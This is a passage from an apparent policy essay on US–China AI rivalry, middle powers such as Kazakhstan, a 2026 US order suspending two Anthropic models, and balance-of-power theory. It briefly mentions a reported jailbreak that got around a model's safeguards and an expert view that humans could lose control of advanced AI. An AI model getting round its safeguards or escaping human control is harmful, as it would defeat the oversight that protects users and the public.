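Tiered Access is the most promising scenario for a pivot, but only if China has closed models nearly as good as the best American ones, and both are well ahead of anything a country can download. Each leader would then have something valuable to offer in return for loyalty. If only the United States had the best systems, other countries would have just one supplier. The two Carnegie variables do not cover this condition; the frontier premium compares the best systems with cheap ones, not American systems with Chinese ones. Slow progress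 would also give a third state time to bargain, and give the leaders time to notice how losing that state's support had hurt them.

A small gap makes it easier to switch suppliers but lowers the value of doing so. Any government could download a good model and would owe neither leader much for it. In Adopt for Advantage, the two leaders might still compete to get a large market like India or Europe to use their chips, clouds and standards. In Transform or Die, progress would be so fast that any bargain might be outdated within months.

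The world in late 2026 has features of more than one scenario. In June Washington briefly cut off foreign access to two of the most advanced American models, which fits Chokepoint World. Yet the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only three or four months. The oiip paper compares this repeated catching-up to a rubber band and calls it a great equaliser "for now". But when progress is fast, models a few months apart can differ greatly in capability.

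### Could a coalition do what no member can?

Several proposals call for a coalition because no middle power is large enough alone. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* identifies scale as the constraint shared by Britain and Canada, and wants them to combine expertise, resources and standards. The Quincy Institute's *Workarounding While the International Order Fractures* presents a new database of agreements that middle powers have made with each other to get around both great powers. Middle powers are therefore already cooperating, though an agreement between two governments is much easier than a joint AI programme.

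Brookings makes the fullest case for pooling resources. Europe has capital and a continental market, Japan has robots and data from decades of factory work, and South Korea has memory chips and competitive models. Brookings argues that none of them should try to match the leaders in every area. Under its proposal for "modular sovereignty", they would share what needs scale, such as large training runs and computing centres, and each would keep control of how it used the results.

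The coalition would concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and other systems where buyers care about who controls the technology as well as what it costs. Governments would promise to buy from it, which would give companies a reason to invest. Members would get access in proportion to what they contributed, and the largest spending decisions would need a supermajority, so no single member could block them.

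Europe has two precedents for this sort of project. Airbus succeeded as an aircraft maker because it had a company, a budget and firm orders. Gaia-X, a plan for a European cloud, had a standards association and little capital, and never produced a rival to the American providers. Brookings estimates that a coalition on the Airbus model would need several hundred billion dollars over several years. Existing European and national funds could supply only tens of billions.

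Even if it found the money, this coalition would not be a pivot. Brookings advises members not to use their chokepoints to apply pressure, since that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. The coalition's aim is to keep services such as trains running if Washington or Beijing cuts off access. That is sensible, but it requires spare capacity rather than a threat to change sides.

A bolder coalition might struggle to make such a threat because its members want different things. Japan and Taiwan are most afraid of China, Poland is most afraid of Russia, and India does not want to join any bloc. Germany's research ties shifted towards the United States, Spain's towards China and France's towards both, while ties among the most productive European countries weakened.

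Each leading power could also offer one coalition member a separate deal. If South Korea got secure access to American chips by leaving, the others would have less to bargain with and more reason to leave. A coalition therefore has to decide again every time a member gets a better offer, whereas the third player in a three-player model decides once. Reaching agreement is harder when decisions need unanimous consent, as the EU's long-term budget does.

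In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Gideon Rachman adds that smaller countries are already dangerously dependent, and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. This is a better argument against expecting a pivot than against pooling, because dependence is the reason to pool, while countries that need both leaders' technology can hardly risk provoking either.

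Some writers think middle powers should bargain as partners of the United States. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that the United States can match China's scale only through a coalition, which suggests that allies could ask for a lot in return for joining. The research organisation Forethought advises allies to help the United States beat China and to make sure they are rewarded with continued access to the best AI. It admits that securing this access is hard, and asks what Britain could realistically do if Washington refused. A partner that would never leave the alliance has to rely on its ally's goodwill or on control of a chokepoint.

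Anton Leicht, a Carnegie researcher, has suggested that Europe should combine its industrial data and expertise with American laboratories' models. Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, calls this a recipe for further capture. The danger is real, because factories that rely on an American model will find it expensive to switch, and Europe can bargain with its data only while it still controls it. But refusing American models would not give Europe any of its own, so Caffarra's criticism works best as an argument for keeping the data portable.

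Others think middle powers need not worry about reaching the frontier. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that they can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. The Tony Blair Institute likewise expects most of AI's value to come from using it. If they are right, a country could become rich from AI without being a third AI power in any of the three senses. It would still need a supplier willing to keep selling it access, or a good enough open model.

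### Are the companies the third actor?

The third actor may be a group of technology companies rather than a state. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Segal quotes the political analyst Ian Bremmer, who thinks technology companies exercise "a form of sovereignty" over digital space. They could set technical and safety standards before governments do, or cut a weaker state off from models or data in a dispute over taxes or content rules. In February 2026 researchers at OpenAI wrote that private spending on advanced AI might already exceed the military research budgets of nearly every country.

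American AI companies are powerful, but they belong to the American side. Their headquarters, most of their computers and many of their staff are subject to American law. When Washington ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreigners from its two most advanced models, the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. It complied even though it had already clashed with the Pentagon that year. Chinese companies have even less room to refuse their government.

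Nvidia comes closest to a pivot's position, because American and Chinese companies both want its chips and it wants to sell to both. But it cannot freely choose its customers. In 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and later reversed the decision. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. Nvidia could lobby both governments, but it could not threaten to supply one country instead of the other.

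The companies matter more to countries that have no power over them. Schwab and colleagues write that middle powers have to govern models built by companies they can neither license nor tax. If a small country's hospitals and ministries run on one American company's cloud, that company's decisions could affect the country almost as much as the US government's.

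## How Washington and Beijing limit a third power's choices

A third power can play the United States and China off against each other only while both tolerate it. Either can force the third power to choose by refusing to deal with any state that also works with its rival. The two can also settle with each other, as Germany and the Soviet Union did over Poland in 1939, and then neither has to compete for anyone's support. In 2026 Washington began to demand exclusivity from its AI partners while also negotiating with Beijing.

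### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains that AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips, factories and data centres. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. India, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, the European Union and Kazakhstan had joined by then. Taiwan, whose factories matter most to the supply chain, started with only guest status, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*.

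Pax Silica's members want to rely less on suppliers that might cut them off, mainly China. They promise to coordinate their policies and encourage investment in each other's industries. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) describes a planned "Pax Pass", which would speed partners' AI goods through Panama with pre-approved processing and cargo checks. A separate statement on AI, with 35 signatories, commits governments to favour growth over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

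China has backed its own group, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, founded it in July 2026. In *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, the economist Alicia García Herrero (2026) describes WAICO as an intergovernmental body centred on open-source models and the Global South. Its members hope to influence the standards that AI systems will have to meet.

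On paper, Pax Silica is mainly about making and shipping things, while WAICO is mainly about rules and open models, so a country could reasonably want to join both.

### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June 2026 to sign his country up to Pax Silica. Three weeks later he was in Shanghai to make it a founding member of WAICO. ABC News' *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026) presents this as a rare case of a country trying to work with both blocs.

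Kazakhstan has only about 21 million people, but it has minerals needed for AI hardware and cheap electricity for data centres. Its government signed a deal worth up to $10 billion, involving the American company Nvidia, to build a "data center valley", and local officials put Chinese direct investment in 2025 at a record $2.8 billion. These figures don't show which side matters more, because the first is the maximum value of a project not yet built and the second is a single year's investment. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, said that "everyone is hedging" and that Kazakhstan did not want a binary choice. She also called its position "very precarious".

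The State Department has since given her a reason to worry. In a statement that ABC News reported in October, it said countries could not be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives that promote "a competing vision for super intelligence". ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general.) The statement did not name WAICO but very likely referred to it.

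The word "substantively" is vague. Kazakhstan may be allowed to attend WAICO's meetings as long as it doesn't adopt WAICO's standards, or signing the founding agreement may already have been too much. The vagueness suits Washington, which can keep a useful member while discouraging others from joining WAICO. In late October Kazakhstan was still a member of both groups, so it had not yet lost its place under the rule.

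The power-weighted scores showed why a strong state might force a small one to choose, and why the small one might obey. The Emirati company G42 faced the same choice when it gave up its Chinese holdings before Microsoft invested. Kazakhstan is somewhat better placed because it borders China, which makes a clean break almost unthinkable, and because Washington wants its minerals. The more Beijing restricts its mineral exports, the more Washington would lose by expelling Kazakhstan, which might supply some of the same materials.

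China's public position is more relaxed. Its embassy in Washington said that the two countries should use their strengths in AI rather than guard against each other. Kyle Chan of Brookings told ABC News that the difference in tone arises because Washington already has a network of allies, while Beijing still has to build one. His explanation is convincing, and it implies that China might ask for exclusivity too if it built a strong coalition.

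### The June cut-off

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. A note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

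The order cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor software flaws, all previously known. It obeyed the order but said that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

Washington then restored access in stages. In late June it let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if the company falls short or circumstances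 change. In the same weeks OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

Washington asked nothing of foreign governments, not even exclusivity, and an ally that had never dealt with China lost access just as quickly as anyone else. This worried countries that had hoped loyalty would make them secure. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable. Many European politicians called it a "kill switch". The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug the infrastructure they control.

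The export controls probably did little harm. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, pointed out that OpenAI's similarly capable GPT-5.5 was still on sale and that open models were only months behind. European governments had not yet built the leading American models into their administration or critical infrastructure. The exception was cyber defence, where getting the best model a few weeks late can matter a great deal. Shamir's argument is sound for June 2026, but it gets weaker as more hospitals and ministries come to rely on particular models.

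The episode also bears on how a country can protect itself. Shamir suggests that Europe should build data centres that American laboratories need, so that cutting Europe off would hurt them too. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) accepts that hosting data and compute in France might help in negotiations but argues that it would not stop Washington from switching off an American service. The council is right on this point, because the order relied on an American company's duty to obey American law, wherever its servers were. Shamir's proposal would make such an order more harmful to American laboratories, but Washington could still issue one.

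The June order caused considerable disruption in the United States. It took the models away from American customers as well, and it barred foreign researchers at Anthropic from using their own company's best models. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts signed an open letter within a week asking the government to lift it. An order this broad is hard to use as a threat against one country. If companies learn to block users by nationality or location, Washington could aim the next order at a single government with far less harm to itself.

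Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton business school, told Nolan that unilateral control might give the United States more leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend on it less over time. The EU's behaviour fits the short-term part of his prediction. On 25 June, with the order still in force, the European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presented this as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty. Officials had surely prepared the signature before 12 June, but they could have postponed it. India had joined in February at a ceremony where Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, declared "no to weaponised dependency", as reported in Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026). Four months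 later, his own government weaponised its partners' dependency through the order.

It is harder to judge whether allies will depend less on America in the long run. On 3 June, the European Commission had already proposed a package to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The cut-off increased political support for that plan but did not provide funding for it.

### What Beijing can offer and withhold

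China's greatest attraction is price. García Herrero reports that DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million tokens (pieces of text that a model reads), while GPT-5.5 costs $5, or about 36 times as much. She also reports that the American share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, has fallen from about 70 per cent to about 30 per cent in a year. OpenRouter's customers can switch easily and tend to shop around, so this exaggerates the shift in the wider market, and American laboratories still dominate the expensive end. But the shift away from American models is clear enough, and it began long before the June cut-off.

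Cheap open models win friends, but they give Beijing little leverage because it can't take them back. It can, however, restrict mineral exports. China controls much of the world's supply of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, and in 2025 it imposed strict export licensing on them in response to American tariffs. CFR's *Making Sense of the Trump-Xi Summit* notes that the rules also covered magnets and the related technology and know-how. The restrictions cut supplies to other countries as well as to the United States. A truce in October 2025 paused the harshest rules, and in September 2026 the two governments extended it by two months.

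A third power therefore has to consider pressure from both sides. Washington can withhold chips and the best closed models, while Beijing can withhold the materials that factories need. Beijing has punished small states before. After Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name in 2021, Chinese customs would not clear Lithuanian exporters' goods. That dispute was about Taiwan, not AI, but a government thinking of enforcing American chip rules against China would remember it.

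Chinese finance limits a country's choices more gradually. Xi met Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, in July to expand cooperation under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme for building infrastructure abroad. Railways and power lines give a government more to lose in a quarrel with Beijing, even though they don't commit the country to Chinese AI.

### What Trump and Xi agreed on AI

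Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and made a little more progress on AI each time. They expect to meet again in Miami in December.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to open a dialogue between their governments. The last official one took place in May 2024, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Accounts of the meeting differ. MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) reported agreement on shared guardrails for advanced models. But CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found that only the Chinese government had announced a dialogue, and without a date. It seems best to treat the dialogue as a Chinese proposal that Trump did not reject.

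By September both governments were willing to put agreements in writing. After Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November, and a channel for the two sides to alert each other to serious AI incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

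The leaders wanted different things from these talks. Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump said he wanted to preserve the American lead. In early November, his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, nevertheless expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, though he warned against illusions about their differences, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

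Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, the same day as their three-way meeting with Putin, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The most specific result concerned war. Bessent said the next day that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but he spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of "major" operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An air defence system that fires on incoming missiles within seconds would break the broader rule but might not break the narrower one. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

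DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* records that the United States had eased some chip export controls by the May summit, including those on Nvidia's H200. But on 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips again. Bessent said that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few because they were trying to build their own.

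The new rules also cover chips in third-country data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. A country that hosts American chips therefore can't freely sell access to them to both sides, even though it supplies the building, the electricity and perhaps the chips themselves. The rules restrict a would-be pivot more directly than the State Department's statement does, and they could easily apply to Kazakhstan's planned data centres.

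The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written by American and Chinese specialists, argues that without agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up, the leaders' support for the AI agreements produces "a channel rather than a process". A channel can still be useful, and it doesn't require either side to give up chips, models or customers. If an AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's network, for example, a quick American explanation might prevent retaliation.

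A deeper settlement would have to slow the race, and neither president wants that. Before the September summit, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for developers to "pace the frontier", and the heads of several other laboratories supported him. He also wanted tighter export controls to keep the democracies' lead as large as possible. China's foreign ministry dismissed the proposal as fearmongering, and Trump also rejected a slowdown. García Herrero thinks China had good reason to refuse, because a pause would hold it back while it is narrowing the gap in models and adding power stations faster than the United States.

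### How it looked to those left out

García Herrero describes an "N-2 problem", where "N-2" means everyone except the two leaders. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, supported pacing on 16 September, and eight EU countries backed a call at the United Nations for control of frontier models. Neither had any visible effect on the summit a week later. García Herrero expects a "G2" that manages its own accidents, an American club for allies, a Chinese club for the Global South, and a European Union that regulates products it doesn't make.

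Aditya Vashistha (2026) also argues, in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, that the rest of the world has little say in how the two powers build, test and govern AI. The Elcano Institute partly blames Europe, whose divided chip policy weakens its bargaining position, and adds that a fragmented Europe is easier for the United States to manage.

An incident channel between Washington and Beijing excludes Brussels and Delhi but does not necessarily harm them. It imposes no duties on them, and they would be safer if it prevented a war. Such a channel is at most a very small part of a condominium, or joint rule by the two powers. Brussels and Delhi have a stronger grievance if the two powers set rules that affect everyone. If Washington and Beijing agree on how to test advanced models, other governments may find those tests already built into every product they can buy.

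Other countries have most to fear from a joint agreement between Washington and Beijing to limit the release of powerful model weights. They could see it as Mao saw the 1963 test ban. It would make misuse harder, but it would also remove the fallback that made the June cut-off bearable. Nobody has reported such a deal, but AI Frontiers suggested that misuse could become harmful enough to make even China restrict its open releases. The two governments would then have a common interest that most other countries do not share.

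### Naming the pattern

The pattern depends on which state is the third player and on whether US-China relations count as friendly or hostile.

| Third state | If the US and China are hostile | If the US and China are friendly |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan, friendly with both | Romantic triangle, Kazakhstan as pivot | Ménage à trois |
| Japan, friendly only with the US | Stable marriage, China as outcast | Romantic triangle, US as pivot |
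| Russia, friendly only with China | Stable marriage, US as outcast | Romantic triangle, China as pivot |

In AI, the relationship between Washington and Beijing is better read as hostile. The two governments have agreed to avoid accidents, but this resembles détente rather than alignment, because each still tries to stop the other from winning. Washington tightened its chip rules the same week as the Shenzhen summit. If so, the main pattern is two stable marriages, one centered on Washington and the other on Beijing, with a few states like Kazakhstan in between.

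Relations between Washington and Beijing are harder to classify as friendly or hostile than they look. The two governments reached new agreements in 2026 and met more often. If American relations with Moscow in 1972 count as friendly, it is awkward to call the present relationship with Beijing hostile. If it is friendly, the United States has become the pivot between China and Japan, and Japan should worry about what Trump might concede to Xi.

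The European Union is hard to place in any row because it trades heavily with China but distrusts Beijing over Russia. It belongs with Kazakhstan if trade matters more, or with Japan if the security dispute does.

Kazakhstan's label is the most misleading. Its relations with the United States and China fit the pattern of a pivot, but the contest between the two powers would hardly change if Kazakhstan left either club. It therefore fails Dittmer's test of importance and is a hedger that belongs to both clubs.

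### Can a country stay neutral?

In July 2025 Anton Leicht argued in AI Frontiers that whether other countries can stay neutral depends on what Washington and Beijing think they are competing for. If the two powers expect AI to decide wars, middle powers have to pick a patron, and need to be hard to replace and good at preventing leaks. If the two powers treat AI more like oil, as something to sell, any country with enough income can buy from either and balance between them. Leicht thought the second case might be the most stable.

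His third possibility is that the powers follow different strategies. The United States restricts access, hoping to stay ahead, while China, unable to catch up quickly, spreads cheap or open models to win friends and revenue. Other countries must then choose between costly alignment with Washington, which brings the best systems, and cheaper alignment with Beijing. They may regret choosing Beijing if the restricted systems suddenly turn out to matter.

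This comes closest to describing 2026, but Washington has not followed a single strategy. In June the administration shut foreigners out of two leading models and, 13 days later, gathered 35 signatures for a statement on the opportunities of AI. A State Department representative told The National that American dominance in technology and the protection of critical technologies were "not mutually exclusive". That may be true, but a partner can't plan around a supplier that wants to sell it everything and reserves the right to stop. Leicht's prediction also assumed that China would lag by about six months. The best open models are now only three or four months behind, so choosing them means giving up less capability than he expected, at least outside cyber defence.

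Chan is more hopeful about the countries in the middle. He argues that these "swing countries" have gained power because Beijing has to court them. Indonesia, like Kazakhstan, has resources to bargain with. The investments in Kazakhstan support his view, as does Washington's apparent willingness to let the country stay in both groups for now. Other experts who spoke to ABC News thought the freedom to choose might be narrowing.

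Swing countries' choices have already narrowed for advanced chips. They want hardware from Washington more than anything else, and Washington attaches conditions to it. Beijing cannot make a better offer because China is short of chips itself. Swing countries still have plenty of choice in models, and Chinese companies keep adding to it. A country can run a Chinese model on American chips today and get the better part of both offers, but an American rule against this would end the arrangement.

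The number of partners each power has further weakens Chan's argument. Beijing has 28 founding members besides Kazakhstan, and Washington has two dozen partners, so a single swing country can ask for investment but seldom for a change in either power's policy. To get more, it would need something the others don't have, or have to bargain jointly with them.

The two views also conflict less than they seem to, because a state's bargaining power can peak just before it has to choose. Italy received its best offers in the months before it entered the First World War in 1915, and could not enforce all of them afterwards. If Washington starts to enforce exclusivity, Kazakhstan may briefly get better offers from both Washington and Beijing than ever before. It would be wise to have the chips delivered and the power stations built before it chooses.

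## Whether shifting alignments would destabilise a three-way AI rivalry

A third power with its own frontier models and enough chips to keep training them would matter far more to the United States and China than Kazakhstan does. If it changed sides, one of the other two would face both rivals together. No country is in that position yet, but international relations scholars have disagreed since the 1970s about whether three great powers are more dangerous than two or five, and much of that dispute applies here.

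### Are three great powers worse than two?

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argued that a system of three powers is unstable because two of them can easily gang up on the third, divide what it owned and make the system bipolar again. He preferred a system of two powers, in which each relies mainly on its own strength and has only one rival to watch.

Motin (2024) explains the reasoning in more detail in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*. Adding a third power to a rivalry between two raises the number of relationships that could end in war from one to three. When there are many powers, a threatened state can look for another ally, and leaders are cautious because they can't be sure who will fight whom. In a group of three, an isolated state has no other potential ally. Any cooperation between the other two could be fatal to it, because they could stop guarding against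 each other and use the freed forces against it.

Motin tests this on three ancient systems: the kingdoms that followed Alexander the Great's empire, China's Three Kingdoms in the third century, and China in the sixth. He concludes that three-power systems have more great wars than others and that the two weaker powers usually ally against the strongest.

The Three Kingdoms show how abruptly alignments can change. In 219 Sun Quan, who ruled the south-east, seized land from his ally Liu Bei while Liu's best-known general was fighting their common enemy in the north. Liu attacked in revenge and lost badly in 222. By the following year their two states were allies again, since neither could resist the north alone. The north conquered Liu's state in 263 and Sun's in 280.

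Three cases are a small sample, and each had a clear strongest, middle and weakest power, so they offer little evidence about three equals. The kingdoms also lacked nuclear weapons, which make trying to eliminate a great power far more dangerous.

Randall Schweller's *Deadly Imbalances* (1998) argues that stability depends on the powers' relative strength and aims as well as their number. Some states are satisfied with what they have. Others, which Schweller calls revisionist, want more and expect to gain more from expansion than they would lose in a war. If all three powers are satisfied, an alliance between two of them need not alarm the third. Two revisionists facing one satisfied power are much more dangerous, because they can agree to divide its possessions.

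Schweller's main case is the late 1930s. He counts Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States as the three poles and puts Britain, France, Italy and Japan a level below. *Realpolitik e teoria da tripolaridade* (Matos, 2022) uses this framework to explain Hitler's defeat. Hitler worried about Soviet growth, which was about 15 times Germany's in percentage terms. In August 1939 he made a pact with Stalin that secured his eastern border and brought him Soviet raw materials, including iron and oil. In return, Germany sent military equipment to the Soviet army, which lagged behind in technology. Hitler invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 and declared war on the United States that December. The other two poles combined against him because he was now at war with both.

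The theory explains why the pact was so valuable to Germany and why breaking it was so damaging. It explains less well why Hitler broke it, which Matos attributes to ideology as much as calculation.

Critics also doubt that there were three poles. Motin points out that Schweller's own figures for 1940 place France among the leading military powers, and that the German army had no obvious edge over the French on the eve of the war. In *Reconsiderations*, a review of the book, Peter T. (2016) objects to the index of industry, population and military strength that Schweller used. It ranked Britain well behind Germany, although Britain had the stronger navy, better access to finance and an empire to draw on. A single number cannot show that Germany had the advantage at first but Britain had it in the long run.

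The same objection applies with more force to AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win.

### What the formal models prove

Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, reached almost the opposite conclusion from Waltz. He modelled states as players that can attack each other, with no higher authority to enforce agreements. He found that systems of two to five states can all be stable, and that a three-state system is, in one well-defined sense, the most stable.

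In this work, a system is "stable" if every state in it can guarantee its own continued existence, as *Balance of Power and System Stability* explains. States in a stable system may still fight and lose territory.

Suppose that A has 45 units of resources, B has 35 and C has 20, and that any state with more than 50 can conquer the rest. A and B attack C. C cannot hold off both, so it concentrates its forces against B and lets A advance. This puts B in danger, because A will soon have more than 50 units and can then conquer B too. B has to stop attacking and help C before that happens, so C survives, though it loses land.

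How much C keeps depends on how fast A can absorb what it takes and how long B needs to redirect its forces. Suppose B needs two weeks. If A gains 1 unit a week, B can wait until A has 48 units before it starts, and C ends up with 15. If A gains 5 units a week, it has 55 by the time B is ready, even if B starts on the first day, and nobody can stop it. B can therefore protect C only when conquest is slow and realignment is quick.

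C might also protect itself by giving A 5 units, which would leave A with 50, B with 35 and C with 15. A would then be as strong as B and C combined, so neither side could beat the other. B would not dare to attack C, because A would need to gain only a little from the fighting to hold more than half of all the units.

*The Balance of Power* (Ordeshook, Niou and Rose, 1989) distinguishes two kinds of stability. A system has "system stability" if no state is in danger of losing its sovereignty, and "resource stability" if power and wealth change only because some economies grow faster than others. C kept its sovereignty but gave up a quarter of its resources, so there was system stability without resource stability.

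Motin gives A 9 points, B 6 and C 3, and assumes that the victors divide what they take in proportion to their strength. If C helps A destroy B, C ends with 4.5 points and a neighbour three times as strong. If C helps B destroy A, it ends with 6 points and a neighbour twice as strong. B also does far better with C than with A, so B and C should combine. But together they have exactly as many points as A, which by the reasoning above would produce a deadlock. Motin's example is meant to explain why three powers fight, but it may be one of the few arrangements in which they would not. Wagner also found that the more stable peaceful arrangements were unequal.

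Motin and Wagner can still both be right, because they measure different things. Motin counts great wars and deliberately sets aside whether the system survives. Wagner looks at whether states survive, which they do partly by fighting. Three powers could go to war every decade and all still exist a century later, but this kind of stability would offer little reassurance if they had nuclear weapons.

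The models also assume that the third power will help the victim. Robert Powell's *In the Shadow of Power* (1999), another formal study of alignment among three states, found no general tendency for states to do so. Fighting drains a state's resources, and it may prefer to stay out or join the likely winner.

Wagner reaches the surprising result that the system may become less stable when states get better at making binding agreements. In the example, B abandons the attack because it can't trust A to stop at a fair share. If A and B could sign an enforceable deal to divide C, that distrust would no longer protect C.

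### The argument that AI makes realignment dangerous

The case for worrying about three AI powers has four premises:

1. Any two of the powers together outweigh the third.
2. Alignments can change faster than the excluded state can adapt.
3. A new partner receives chips, model weights or know-how that nobody can take back.
4. A lead in AI may be decisive.

If all four are true, a state that expects to become the outcast has a reason to race harder, sabotage its rivals' projects, or strike while it still can.

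The first premise fails on compute, because the United States has more than all the others combined. That could change, but adding up shares is also a poor way to measure an AI partnership, because models' capabilities don't add together as armies do. If a country whose best model scores 80 on some test shares it with a country whose best scores 60, the partners have a model that scores 80, not 140. The weaker partner gains a great deal and the stronger one very little, unless they also combine their chips to train a better model. An excluded state that had the best model before the partnership would still have it immediately afterwards.

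Alignments can change fast. The German-Soviet pact lasted less than two years, and the American cut-off of June 2026 began and ended within three weeks. But AI's physical infrastructure changes much more slowly. A country would need years to move its chip industry from one side to the other, and everyone would see it happening.

Those years give the excluded state time to prepare, though it would also need years to build its own chip plants. The main danger of surprise comes from the transfer of model weights and research methods. A company can copy a frontier model's weights onto a few hard drives, and a partner could be running the model the same week. This corresponds to the case in Wagner's model in which A gains 5 units a week and B arrives too late.

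The premise that such gifts can't be taken back is true of weights and know-how, and mostly true of chips, though chips wear out and need replacing. It isn't true of access to a closed model, which the provider can withdraw. Open weights are permanent, but anyone can download them, including the state that the new partnership is meant to exclude. A gift would have to be both permanent and exclusive to shift the balance. Kissinger's satellite photographs met both conditions in 1972, and a private copy of a closed model would too.

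A leading power would hesitate to share a model, however, because a state that has just changed sides might do so again and take the model with it. The more easily alignments shift, the less any leader should be willing to share. Germany supplied equipment to the Soviet army in 1940 and fought that army in 1941. Rapid progress limits the damage from such a defection, because a shared model is likely to be ordinary within a few months. The exception is a model that can speed up AI research, since its recipient could use those months to build a better one.

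### Would a lead be decisive?

The last premise matters most. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion on it into three groups. Those who hold the "dominance doctrine" expect AI to take over AI research, so that even a small lead keeps growing. They expect the leader to use its systems to develop new weapons, missile defences and cyberattacks until it can disarm everyone else with little loss to itself. Those who hold the "extinction doctrine" expect equally fast progress but think humans will lose control of the resulting systems. Those who hold the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to do much of the work that humans do now, without giving any state the power to defeat all the others.

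An outcast would have a clear reason to strike out of fear of its rivals only under the first group. Under the second, it would have a reason to stop everyone, including itself. Under the third, becoming the outcast would be harmful but survivable, like losing a large export market.

Rendall and colleagues find serious arguments on both sides, and nobody can settle the question in advance. AI might help a state locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, which would put the enemy's nuclear deterrent at risk. The political scientist James Fearon replies that defenders could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would struggle to overcome. Others argue that spies would soon copy whatever the leading state had.

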